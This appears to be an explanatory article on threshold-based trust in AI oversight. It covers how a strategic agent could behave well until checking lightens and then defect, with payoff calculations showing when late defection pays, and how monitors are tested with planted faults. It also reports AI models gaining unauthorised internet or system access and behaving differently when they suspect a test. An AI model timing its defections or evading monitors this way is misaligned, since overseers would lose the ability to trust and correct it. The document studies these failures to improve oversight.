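# Threshold-based trust switching in AI oversight: how it can be exploited and defended

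## What threshold-based trust switching is

Threshold-based trust switching is a way of supervising a person or system whose work takes a lot of time or money to check. The supervisor checks closely at first, then checks less once a score or a run of good results passes a set threshold. A buyer who stops inspecting goods from a familiar seller follows this kind of rule, and so does a company that lets an AI system work with less review after a good start.

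A company uses an AI coding agent to write changes to its software, and an engineer reviews every change before it goes in. After 50 changes in a row have passed, the engineer starts to review only one in 20 and accepts the rest unread. The engineer is the *overseer*, the person, institution or program that decides how closely to check (economists say "principal"). The coding program is the *agent*, which can be any party under inspection, whether an AI model, a firm, a seller or a person. Its score is the number of consecutive passes, and 50 is the *trust threshold*. The *check rate* is the probability that the overseer inspects a given action, and it falls from 100% to 5% at the threshold. An agent has a *clean record* if no check has found a violation. To *defect* is to act against the overseer's interest for the agent's own gain, for instance by faking a test result to finish a task sooner.

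In this setting, an overseer *trusts* an agent to the extent that it checks the agent less often. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues for this definition on practical grounds, because an outsider can see whether an overseer checks. Trust defined as a state of mind would be hard to measure in a person or in a language model, whose internal states are hard to interpret, and trust defined as cooperation would mix up a cause with its effect. One odd consequence of this definition is that an engineer who privately doubts a coding agent but reads only one change in 20 trusts it more than a confident colleague who reads them all.

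Perret and colleagues formalize the definition in a repeated game between two players, who each cooperate or defect in every round. Checking what the other player did reduces a player's payoff by a small amount, ε. In their "trust-based cooperation" strategy, a player starts by checking every round and responding in kind. It keeps a score, the partner's cooperative moves minus its defections. Once the score exceeds a threshold θ, the player cooperates every round and checks only with probability p. If a check then reveals a defection, the player goes back to checking every round for the rest of the game. In the coding example, θ corresponds to the 50 passes, p to one in 20, and ε to the engineer's time. The scores differ slightly, since a defection in the game subtracts one point, while a failed review resets the coding agent's run to zero.

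### Why overseers check less

If the coding agent's first 50 changes all pass, the engineer reads about 98 of the first 1,000 changes instead of all of them. At 15 minutes per review, that takes roughly 24 hours instead of 250.

Software companies have strong reasons to want such a saving. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing other people's changes. Some 56% said that keeping up with the volume had become harder since AI began to help write code, and 22% said it had become easier. In addition, 47% said they now more often reviewed changes less thoroughly than they wanted to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) records a rise from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests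 (proposed code changes) per active developer between early 2025 and April 2026 at a company that had ordered a doubling of output. Each AI-written change may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises repository studies which found that many changes written by AI agents already receive no human review. Companies without a threshold rule would therefore often not review every change anyway. A company that sets a threshold at least decides which changes to leave unread, and when.

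Game theorists find the same pressure in simulated populations, where players copy whichever strategies earn more. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), an earlier study of trust-based strategies, players who checked every round did about as well as trusting players when checking didn't reduce their payoffs. When it did, the reduction limited the constant checkers' success, and the presence of trust-based strategies raised the overall level of cooperation, even though one of those strategies was designed to exploit trusting players. Perret and colleagues add a second benefit of checking rarely, which is that a player will overlook an occasional honest mistake and so avoid a pointless feud. This benefit carries over poorly to software, where an overlooked mistake is a bug in the product.

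### Upgrades and downgrades

A switch to lighter checking is an *upgrade*, and a switch back to closer checking is a *downgrade*. The coding agent earns its upgrade under full review, after the engineer has inspected 50 changes. Once it is upgraded, the engineer reads only one change in 20, so any downgrade has to be based on those changes or on damage that later becomes apparent without review. The overseer therefore has the least information about the agent when it might need to withdraw trust. Designers also have to decide how long a downgrade lasts. The company could return the coding agent to full review for another 50 changes, or permanently, as the trusting player does in Perret and colleagues' game.

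OpenAI trusts its own models in stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by staff) and external deployment (release to customers). A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the company keeps its most capable models off the internet because it does not think it can yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone. In internal deployment, models gain access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

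This differs from the coding example in two ways. People at OpenAI judge whether the model is ready, whereas the coding agent's upgrade follows automatically from a count. The check rate also hardly changes at the first step, because OpenAI still monitors all staff use of its most capable models, as it does in research. But the model's reach grows, so a mistake or a defection can do more harm. If trust strictly means reduced checking, then moving a model into staff use is only partly an act of trust.

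OpenAI has also moved in the other direction, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff halted it. According to 日本時事新聞, a central system can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

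### Trust in an agent and trust in its monitor

Suppose the company adds a *monitor*, a second AI program that reads every change and reports problems to the engineer. The engineer can now save time by reading fewer of the coding agent's changes because the agent has done well, or by rereading fewer of the changes that the monitor has passed because the monitor has done well. These are easy to confuse because the engineer reads less code either way. But if the monitor misses problems, the coding agent's record may be clean only because the monitor didn't report them.

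Both kinds of trust appear in Newman and colleagues' interviews. Reviewers used to check code less closely when its author usually wrote code that worked. One developer said this no longer helped because reviewers can't tell how far the named author engaged with what the AI wrote, so every change now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's work. The author's record is based on code the author wrote, but an AI may be writing the code now. A company that replaces the model inside its coding agent after 50 passes has a similar problem, because those passes came from the old model.

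Other developers in the study had shifted their trust to the monitor. Those who could rely on AI review to clear up many defects felt freer to focus on the design and purpose of a change. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI for review. Asked what they did with AI-generated comments on changes they were reviewing, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. This is sensible, but it mainly catches false alarms and does little to reveal problems the monitor didn't flag. An overseer can check for such misses with a *planted test*, a known violation inserted to see whether the monitor reports it.

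### Reliable, careless and strategic agents

Three kinds of agent can look the same at the 50th pass. A reliable agent does acceptable work whether or not anyone checks. A careless agent makes mistakes at a steady rate, regardless of the engineer's attention. A strategic agent follows a *strategic policy*, a rule of behaviour that takes into account how present conduct changes later checking.

A careless agent can reach the trust threshold by luck. If one change in 100 is bad, the chance of 50 good ones in a row is about 60%, so a short clean record is weak evidence that an agent is careful. Reviewers will also miss some of the bad changes they check. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 40% of respondents said they met subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted writing, while 26% said they met it less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended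 problem but broke the way most people viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging the code.

The effect of the upgrade depends on which of the three kinds of agent the company has. With a reliable agent, the company saves the engineer's time and loses nothing. With the careless agent just described, about ten of the next 1,000 changes will be bad, as before, but the engineer will read an average of only 0.5 of those ten. The company can at least estimate that loss in advance from the agent's error rate. It can't do this with a strategic agent, because the error rate under full review doesn't predict the error rate afterwards.

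The definition of a strategic policy covers only the pattern of behaviour, so a policy can meet it without malice or anything much like planning. For example, Perret and colleagues' game includes a strategy of "trust-based defection", which a programmer could write in a few lines. It cooperates until the threshold θ and defects in every round after that.

The central problem with threshold rules is that the company cannot save the engineer's time by checking less without also making defection less risky for the agent. The engineer is certain to review a defection in the coding agent's 50th change, but one in the 51st has a 95% chance of going in unread, or higher if the agent can predict which changes the engineer will check. An agent that knows the rule, or whose behaviour has come to fit it, can wait until the check rate drops before defecting. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what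 the agent could gain and how much it would lose if an inspection caught it.

### An early warning from robot supervision

Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019) describe this danger in *To Monitor Or Not*, a study of people supervising a robot. They too treat trust as a decision not to watch, and assume that watching takes the supervisor's time and mental effort.

In their main example, a robot has to bring an employee a coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from the reception desk. It can make two trips or carry both on one tray, which is quicker but might spill coffee on the parcel. Some supervisors accept the single tray and others consider it unsafe, and the robot does not know which kind it has. Counting both planning and execution, the two trips cost the robot 17.80 units and the single tray costs 13.54. If a supervisor who objects watches the robot and stops it halfway, the single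 tray costs 26.54, most of which is a penalty for failing to deliver.

Let m be the probability that such a supervisor is watching. The single tray then has an expected cost of 13.54 + 13m, so two trips are better for the robot when 13m is greater than 4.26, or m is above about 0.33. The supervisor can therefore look away two thirds of the time and the robot will still make both trips. The exact fraction means little outside the example because the researchers chose the penalty. But the reasoning does show that partial checking can be enough, as long as the supervisor checks often enough that the shortcut isn't worthwhile.

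The researchers then gave the problem to 32 graduate students, who had to divide an hour between watching the robot and grading exam papers for pay. The best answer was to watch for just under 20 minutes. In the first of five trials, only five students came close to that. Eighteen watched more than they needed to, and nine watched too little and lost money when the robot took the shortcut. Most moved closer to the best answer over the later trials. But 15 students with good average earnings kept changing their approach, and they lost a lot of money when they watched too little.

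The robot could not build up a reputation in this set-up. Each trial stood alone, and the robot did not adapt to what the student had done in the previous one. Sengupta and colleagues also assumed that the robot was not malicious and would not show the supervisor one plan and carry out another. It took the shortcut only because the shortcut required less effort and nobody was likely to be watching.

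They give the warning in their closing remarks on future work, when discussing supervisors and robots that interact repeatedly. They suggest that a robot might choose behaviour that is safe but disadvantageous to itself for a while, so that the human gets used to not watching, and then break that trust when the stakes are high. They offered no model or experiment to show that a robot would do this. Researchers have since built and tested AI oversight schemes that adjust trust based on past behaviour, and the question arises in these schemes.

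## Statistics: what a clean record can show

A clean record puts an upper limit on how often an agent could have been failing. Statisticians can calculate that limit from the number of checks, but it applies to later work only if the agent keeps behaving the same way.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the coding agent fails on each change with probability p, independently of the other changes. The chance of n clean changes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time, and anything higher is treated as implausible. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The limit is about 1% after 300 clean changes and about 6%, or one change in 17, after the 50 in the coding example.

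The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above 1% has less than a 5% chance of producing 300 clean changes. It is not the probability that this particular agent fails less than 1% of the time, which also depends on how common bad agents are.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, which puts the upper limit on the reaction rate at 1.8%. The old substance caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the new one could have caused them twelve times as often and still produced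 none in the first 167 patients.

Checking becomes impractical when violations are rare. To show that an agent defects less than once in 10,000 changes, the engineer would need to read 30,000 clean ones. At 15 minutes each, that would take nearly four years of full-time work. After an upgrade, when the engineer checks only one change in 20, the agent has to make about 6,000 changes before the engineer has read another 300.

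### The assumption a strategic agent breaks

The formula assumes that results are independent and that p stays the same. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied how doubts about independence affect an assessor's confidence. They used a target of at most one failure per 10,000 demands on a safety system, taken from the assessment of the UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, confidence that the system meets the target approaches certainty as clean tests accumulate. If the assessor allows even a 5% chance that failures cluster, confidence under worst-case assumptions rises at first, then falls towards zero.

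An extremely long clean run may have a bad explanation, such as tests that are too easy or a checking method that misses failures. Failures may also be clustered. In the extreme case, a system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure rate of x then passes them all with probability 1 − x, whether there are ten tests or a million, so extra tests provide no more evidence.

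Salako and Zhao's model still has a constant failure rate, and they note that it cannot represent a system that changes over time, for instance through software updates. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future, which is closer to what an overseer wants to know. They too assume that every demand carries the same risk of failure.

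A strategic agent's failure rate is zero before the trust threshold and higher afterwards. Its 300 clean changes put a valid upper limit on its failure rate under full review, but not on its failure rate when only 5% of changes are checked. Raising the threshold to 3,000 changes would not help. An honest agent can also break the assumption of a constant failure rate if the company responds to its good record by giving it harder work.

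### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how far a record should change an overseer's opinion about which kind of agent it has. For example, the company might draw its coding agent from a pool in which 80% are reliable and never fail, 15% are careless and fail on 5% of changes, and 5% are strategic and always produce clean work before the threshold. To update these shares, the overseer multiplies each by the chance that such an agent would produce the record, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

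A careless agent produces 100 clean changes in a row with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, while reliable and strategic agents are certain to do so. Multiplying each type's prior probability by its probability of a clean record gives 0.80, 0.0009 and 0.05. These add up to 0.8509, and dividing each by that total gives the last row of the table.

| Clean changes | Reliable | Careless | Strategic |
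|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 92.9% | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 94.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |

The strategic share rises because the trial period removes only careless agents. The pool starts with 16 reliable agents for every strategic one, and the ratio is still 16 to 1 after 100 or 10,000 clean changes.

The trial period is still worth having. Suppose strategic agents defect on one change in ten once the company trusts them. If the company trusted every agent from the start, 1.25% of changes would be bad. If it waits for 100 clean changes, the figure drops to about 0.6%, but strategic agents cause more than 99% of the remaining bad changes.

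The initial 5% is an assumption that the record cannot correct. An overseer who leaves strategic agents out of the calculation will conclude after 100 clean changes that the agent is 99.9% likely to be reliable. Winkler and colleagues use the contrast agent to show that starting assumptions matter a great deal when nobody has yet seen a failure. If doctors start by expecting about the same risk as with the old substance, the 95% limit after 167 patients is 0.11% instead of 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information to choose the starting assumption, even though that takes judgement, because supposedly neutral assumptions also give very different answers.

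For an AI agent, some of that information has to come from outside its record. For example, in its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers it very unlikely that they have severe undiscovered misalignment (a tendency to act against their developer's intentions) across all situations. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and on how it trained the current ones. Misalignment that appears only in some situations is closer to the behavior of the strategic agent discussed here. Anthropic expects little harm from it, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

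### Upgrading and downgrading on accumulated evidence

A run of 50 changes without a failure is a crude threshold, because the count restarts after each failure and the agent can try again. An agent that fails on 5% of changes has an 8% chance of getting its first 50 right, but it will eventually get 50 in a row right, after about 240 changes on average.

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, which he developed for factory quality control in the 1940s, keeps all the evidence instead. The overseer picks an acceptable failure rate, say 1%, and an unacceptable one, say 5%, and tracks how much more probable the record is under the acceptable rate than under the unacceptable one. This ratio starts at 1. Each clean change multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each failure divides it by 5. The company upgrades the agent if the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it if the ratio falls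 to 1/19. An agent with no failures gets its upgrade after 72 changes. One failure raises the requirement to 111 clean changes, and two failures in the first eight changes lead to rejection.

The limits of 19 and 1/19 follow from the error rates the overseer will accept, here roughly a 5% chance of upgrading an agent with the unacceptable failure rate and the same chance of rejecting one with the acceptable rate. The upper limit is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for agents at either of the two failure rates, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Health statisticians have since applied a version of the test to doctors' results and found that it could have helped expose the English family doctor and murderer Harold Shipman well before his arrest.

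These error rates hold only if failures are independent and the agent's failure rate stays constant. A strategic agent has no failures during the test, so it passes after exactly 72 changes. The chance of wrongly upgrading it is 100%, whatever error rate the overseer chose.

For downgrades, the company needs a method that allows for changes in behaviour. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published one, the *cumulative-sum chart*, in 1954. With the same two failure rates, each failure the engineer finds adds 1.61 points to a score and each clean inspection subtracts 0.04. These are the logarithms of the factors in Wald's test, with the signs reversed. The score never drops below zero, and the company downgrades the agent when it reaches 2.94, the logarithm of 19.

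The floor at zero prevents an agent from saving up credit. Without it, 1,000 clean inspections would put the score at −41, and the agent could then fail 25 times in a row before the score rose above zero again. With the floor, two failures within eight inspected changes always cause a downgrade, no matter how long and clean the earlier record is.

Statisticians describe the errors of such a chart as average waiting times. With these settings, an agent that fails on 1% of changes will be downgraded needlessly about once every 1,060 inspections. If its failure rate jumps to 5%, the downgrade comes after about 62 inspections on average. That is about 62 changes if the engineer reviews every change, but more than 1,200 if the engineer reads one in 20, and about 60 of those will be bad.

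The calculation assumes that the engineer recognises every failure in the changes inspected, and that the agent cannot predict which changes will be inspected. The chart also treats all failures alike and needs at least two before it signals a problem. This is reasonable for ordinary bugs, but a company that finds a deliberately hidden back door in its software should downgrade the agent at once.

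### Evidence about the monitor

If the engineer relies on a monitor, these calculations also depend on its detection rate, the share of violations it reports. With a monitor that reports half of all violations, 300 changes without a report give an upper limit of 2% instead of 1%. In the Bayesian example, 100 changes without a report from the same monitor would leave the careless share at about 1.4% instead of 0.1%.

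Medical researchers have the same difficulty with drug trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, recommends asking of any claim that no harm occurred how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A long trial is weak evidence that a drug is safe if nobody looked carefully for side effects.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor. If one action in 10,000 is a violation, a monitor that never reports anything is right 99.99% of the time. Its detection rate is zero, but an overseer can learn this only by finding some violations another way. Waiting for violations to occur naturally takes too long, since collecting even 100 would require about a million actions.

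Planted tests can show how often a monitor misses violations, because the overseer knows where the violations are. An engineer could insert known faults into copies of ordinary changes, send them through the monitor along with the real changes, and count how many it reports, while making sure that no planted fault reaches the product. The zero-failure bound applies again, this time to misses. If the monitor catches all of 30 planted faults, it could still be missing up to about 10% of such violations. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 tests without a miss.

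A monitor will usually miss some test violations. If it catches 18 out of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, which is too wide a range to base an upgrade on. With 90 out of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%, and with 900 out of 1,000, to about 88% to 92%. A hundred tests is therefore a reasonable minimum for a rough estimate. The overseer needs more tests if there are several kinds of violation, because a monitor may be good at catching one kind and bad at catching another. Dividing 300 tests among ten kinds leaves only 30 for each.

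The result applies only to violations like the planted ones. An engineer in a hurry will tend to plant obvious faults, but the bugs that worried developers in Newman and colleagues' survey were subtle. Planted violations should match the difficulty and setting of real ones, including those that earlier checks missed. They should also look like ordinary work, because a monitor that can tell them apart from real changes could report every planted violation and still let real violations through.

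Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search in which known cases served a similar purpose. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

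Finding four out of four incidents is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. All four also occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, so they are weak evidence about how well the search would find a different sort of incident.

When violations are rare, most of a monitor's reports can be false, so someone has to investigate each report before the overseer downgrades an agent. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly reports 1% of harmless actions. Among 10,000 actions with one violation, it will produce about 100 false reports and usually one true report. Downgrading an agent after every report would mostly punish reliable agents.

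Winkler and colleagues faced this problem in a screening programme for newborns. The daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, and they estimated a 5.3% chance that she had it. Using the 3/n limit as a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate would have lowered this to 1.8%. Likewise, an overseer who cautiously assumes that a monitor has a high false-alarm rate can dismiss a real violation.

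### When the agent suspects a test

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic believes this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic reported that the earlier Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words, so counting the remarks underestimates how often it occurs.

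Anthropic has also looked for this awareness in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Mythos 5.2. A judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts from automated audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to discount a good result.

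*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. In an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one environment for this comparison and calls the findings very tentative. But if the result holds more widely, an overseer who measured Fable 5.2 only in obvious tests would underestimate its rate of shortcuts by a factor of almost five.

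In the Bayesian example, suppose that strategic agents always behave well when they suspect a check and defect on 5% of changes when they do not. If they never suspect a check, 100 clean changes reduce their share of the pool from 5% to about 0.04%. If they suspect a check on 90 of the 100, their share falls only to 3.6%, because only the other ten could have exposed them. In the coding example, the engineer reads every change before the upgrade, so an agent that knows this suspects a check on every change in its record.

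## Game theory: when it pays to behave well and then defect

An overseer can't tell from a clean record whether an agent is waiting for lighter checks, but can assess whether the agent would gain by waiting. Game theorists assign each outcome a *payoff*, a number for how much a player values it, and compare the payoffs from different strategies. An agent that defects after an upgrade to lighter checks earns more per round until a check finds a defection, and usually less from then on. Whether it gains overall depends mainly on the check rate, the gain from each defection and how much it stands to lose in later rounds.

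### The threshold-trust model

Perret and colleagues study their trust-based strategies in a game of r rounds. Two players who both cooperate in a round earn R each, and two who both defect earn P each. If only one defects, that player earns T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator earns S. Perret and colleagues set R to 1 and P to 0, so payoffs are measured in rounds of mutual cooperation. They vary T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. When T is above 1 and S is below 0, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

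The trusting player begins with *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. As before, each check lowers the trusting player's payoff by ε, θ is the score at which trust begins, and p is the check rate from then on. The defector cooperates until its score reaches θ and then always defects.

In each of the first θ rounds, the defector earns 1 − ε. It pays for checks too, because in this model it also begins with tit-for-tat. In the first round after the threshold, it defects against a cooperating partner and earns T. It earns T again in the next round only if the partner did not check, which has probability 1 − p, and in the round after that with probability (1 − p)². After a check finds a defection, both players defect and earn 0. The expected total from the r − θ rounds after the threshold is therefore

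T × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(r−θ−1)] = T × [1 − (1 − p)^(r−θ)] / p.

Adding the first θ rounds and dividing by r gives the defector's average payoff per round:

[θ(1 − ε) + T(1 − (1 − p)^(r−θ))/p] / r.

If many rounds remain after the threshold, (1 − p)^(r−θ) is close to zero and the defector can expect about 1/p profitable defections, because a check that happens with probability p in each round takes 1/p rounds on average to occur. If p is 1/20, for example, the defector can expect about 20. This count includes the defection that the check detects, which is still profitable because the partner had already cooperated in that round. If few rounds remain, the game may end before any check, so the average number of profitable defections is lower.

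### A worked example

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, θ is 10, T is 1.5, and checking doesn't reduce the checker's payoff, so ε is 0. A player who always cooperates with a trusting partner earns 1.00 a round. The table shows what happens if that player defects after the threshold instead. The last column assumes that S is −1.

| Check rate p | Profitable defections, on average | Chance that no check finds a defection | Defector's average payoff | Trusting player's average payoff |
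|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 72.6 | 64% | 1.19 | −0.63 |
| 1% | 59.5 | 40% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| 5% | 19.8 | 1% | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 25% | 4.0 | under 0.1% | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Defecting at the threshold gives a higher payoff than steady cooperation if the check rate is below about 0.98%. At 5%, the rate in the coding example, the defector's payoff is less than half that of a steady cooperator. Light checking can therefore deter an agent that responds to incentives. It protects much less against one that defects anyway, since the trusting player still ends up with a negative payoff at 5%.

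The result also depends heavily on T, which an overseer rarely knows. At a check rate of 5%, defection becomes worthwhile once T exceeds about 4.5. A single act with a very large gain could easily exceed that, but Perret and colleagues don't consider values of T above 2.

### Why a higher threshold only delays defection

An overseer who demands a longer record can make defection more profitable than steady cooperation. In the example with a 1% check rate, raising θ from 10 to 50 increases the defector's average payoff from 0.99 to 1.09. The longer trial leaves only 50 rounds after the upgrade instead of 90, so the defector has less to lose from discovery. The overseer still benefits from a drop in the average number of profitable defections, from about 60 to about 39.

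If nobody knows when the game will end, θ has no effect on the incentive at all. Suppose there is a 1% chance after each round that the game stops, so that 99 more rounds follow on average. A defection earns an extra 0.5 now and, with probability p, costs the agent 99 future rounds worth 1 each. It pays if 0.5 is greater than 99p, or if p is below about 0.5%. This comparison is the same after ten clean rounds as after 10,000. (Perret and colleagues describe their games as ending at random in this way, although their formula treats r as a fixed number.)

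A high threshold can still discourage an agent that cares more about early gains than late ones, or one that the company will probably replace before it reaches the threshold, but a patient agent will wait.

### When trust survives in simulated populations

The formula covers one defector and one trusting player. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* simulates a population of 100 to see which strategies last among many players. Players can always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat, or use either of the trust-based strategies. They copy those who earn more and occasionally try a strategy at random. A strategy's success is the share of time during which the whole population uses it.

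In the standard settings, T is 2, S is −1, r is 50, θ is 3, p is 25% and ε is 0.25. By the formula, a defector then earns only 0.21 a round against a trusting player, while two trusting players earn about 0.93 each. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy for values of ε up to about 0.3. When checking reduced a player's payoff by much more than that, always defecting was the population's strategy most of the time.

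The researchers also varied the stakes by multiplying every payoff except ε. In 20-round games with very low stakes, checks cost too much compared with the benefits of cooperation, and constant defection was the most common strategy. With stakes 1,000 times the standard level, trust-based defection was by far the most common, because 20 rounds were too few to make up for the large early gains from exploiting a partner. In longer games, trusting players did better and remained the most common even at high stakes.

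They also needed to keep checking. When p was very low, tit-for-tat prevailed if the cost of checking was low, trust-based defection if it was moderate, and constant defection if it was high. With a low checking cost and a very low p, adding the trust-based strategies to the population reduced cooperation. Changing θ from 3 to 5 or 10 did not alter the main results.

Perret and colleagues extended the simulations to games with less temptation. In a *stag hunt*, T is below 1, so defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating. Trust-based strategies did not raise cooperation in these games, because players who always cooperated could take over without losing any payoff to checks. The strategies raised cooperation once players sometimes defected by mistake, and trusting players remained fairly common even with an error rate of 5%. Reducing p from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in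 the games with less temptation but decreased it in the prisoner's dilemma. So how far a player can safely reduce checking depends on the temptation the partner faces.

These results are only indirect evidence about AI oversight. Trust-based defectors do badly in a population partly because they meet one another, and when two of them meet, neither earns anything after the threshold. If a company's only coding agent is strategic, the company isn't protected by the rarity such agents would have in a simulated population. But the simulations are pessimistic in one respect, because the defectors know exactly when their partners will start to trust them.

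### AI users and developers

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition of trust to people who use AI products and the developers who make them. A developer earns money when a user adopts its product. Making the product safe adds a cost c, but regulators impose a penalty v on the developer if users adopt an unsafe product. Users can adopt in every round, never adopt, or play tit-for-tat. They can also switch to checking only occasionally, either because a run of safe rounds has led them to trust a developer or because a run of unsafe rounds has led them to give up on it.

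For very large populations, Bashir and colleagues find three possible long-run outcomes:

- Users do not adopt AI and developers make it unsafe. This is stable if unsafe products do users more harm than good.
- Users adopt AI although it is unsafe. This is stable if unsafe products still benefit users a little and the penalty v is smaller than the cost of safety c.
- Users adopt AI and developers make it safe. This is stable if v is greater than c.

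The first and third can both be stable under the same conditions, so a market can remain without adoption even though the penalty is large enough to support safe products.

The outcome depends partly on the cost of checking. In one set of simulations, each user gained 4 from a safe product, c was 0.5 and v was only 0.1, so the penalty alone could not make safety worthwhile. When the checking cost was low, users who kept checking led developers to make safe products. At a checking cost of 0.5, the populations cycled between safe and unsafe development. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted products without checking, developers then switched to unsafe ones, and users stopped using them.

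In these simulations, a minority of careful users can protect the rest. A developer earns 3.5 a round from a safe product. An unsafe product earns 3.9 a round from a user who always adopts, but averages 0.39 a round over ten rounds from a user who checks it and leaves after the first round. Safety is more profitable if at least about 11% of adopters check. The other users can rely on those checks without checking themselves, and the temptation to do so grows the more checking reduces a user's payoff.

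Bashir and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error. Developers' cooperation held up well at a checking cost of 1 but collapsed at 2. When the learners experimented more, users kept a wider mix of strategies, and 56% of developers still made safe products at a cost of 2.

However, each developer strategy in this model is either always safe or always unsafe, so no developer can earn a user's trust and then defect. After several safe rounds, a user knows that the developer will stay safe and, under the model's payoffs, would do best never to check again. The model gives good reason to make checks easy and to have some users who begin by checking, but it can't be used to work out how often to check an agent after an upgrade.

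### Games with a known end

The trust-based defector in Perret and colleagues' model also times its defection poorly, because it defects as soon as it reaches θ. In the 100-round example with a 5% check rate, this earns it 0.40 a round. If it cooperated for 92 rounds and defected only in the last eight, it would earn 1.02 a round, slightly more than a steady cooperator, because being discovered so late would barely reduce its payoff.

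If both players are rational and know when the game will end, each will defect in the last round because there is no later round in which the other can retaliate. Cooperating in the second-to-last round can't change that, so both will defect then too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. Yet in experiments, people often cooperate for much of such a game.

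Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, show that a small doubt about the other player is enough to make cooperation rational. Suppose one player, here the overseer, thinks there is a small probability δ that the agent can only play tit-for-tat, but the agent is in fact self-interested. If the agent defects while the overseer is cooperating, it reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player, and both then defect until the end. It earns at most T from that defection and nothing afterwards. If it keeps cooperating, the overseer continues to think it may be a tit-for-tat player and has a reason to cooperate too.

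Kreps and colleagues use the same payoffs as Perret and colleagues, with R = 1 and P = 0. They prove that the agent will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than (2T − 4S + 2δ)/δ rounds remain. If T is 1.5 and S is −1, this threshold is 72 rounds when δ is 10% and 702 rounds when δ is 1%. These are upper limits on how many rounds can remain when the agent first defects. Kreps and colleagues note that the limits are loose, so defection may begin much later.

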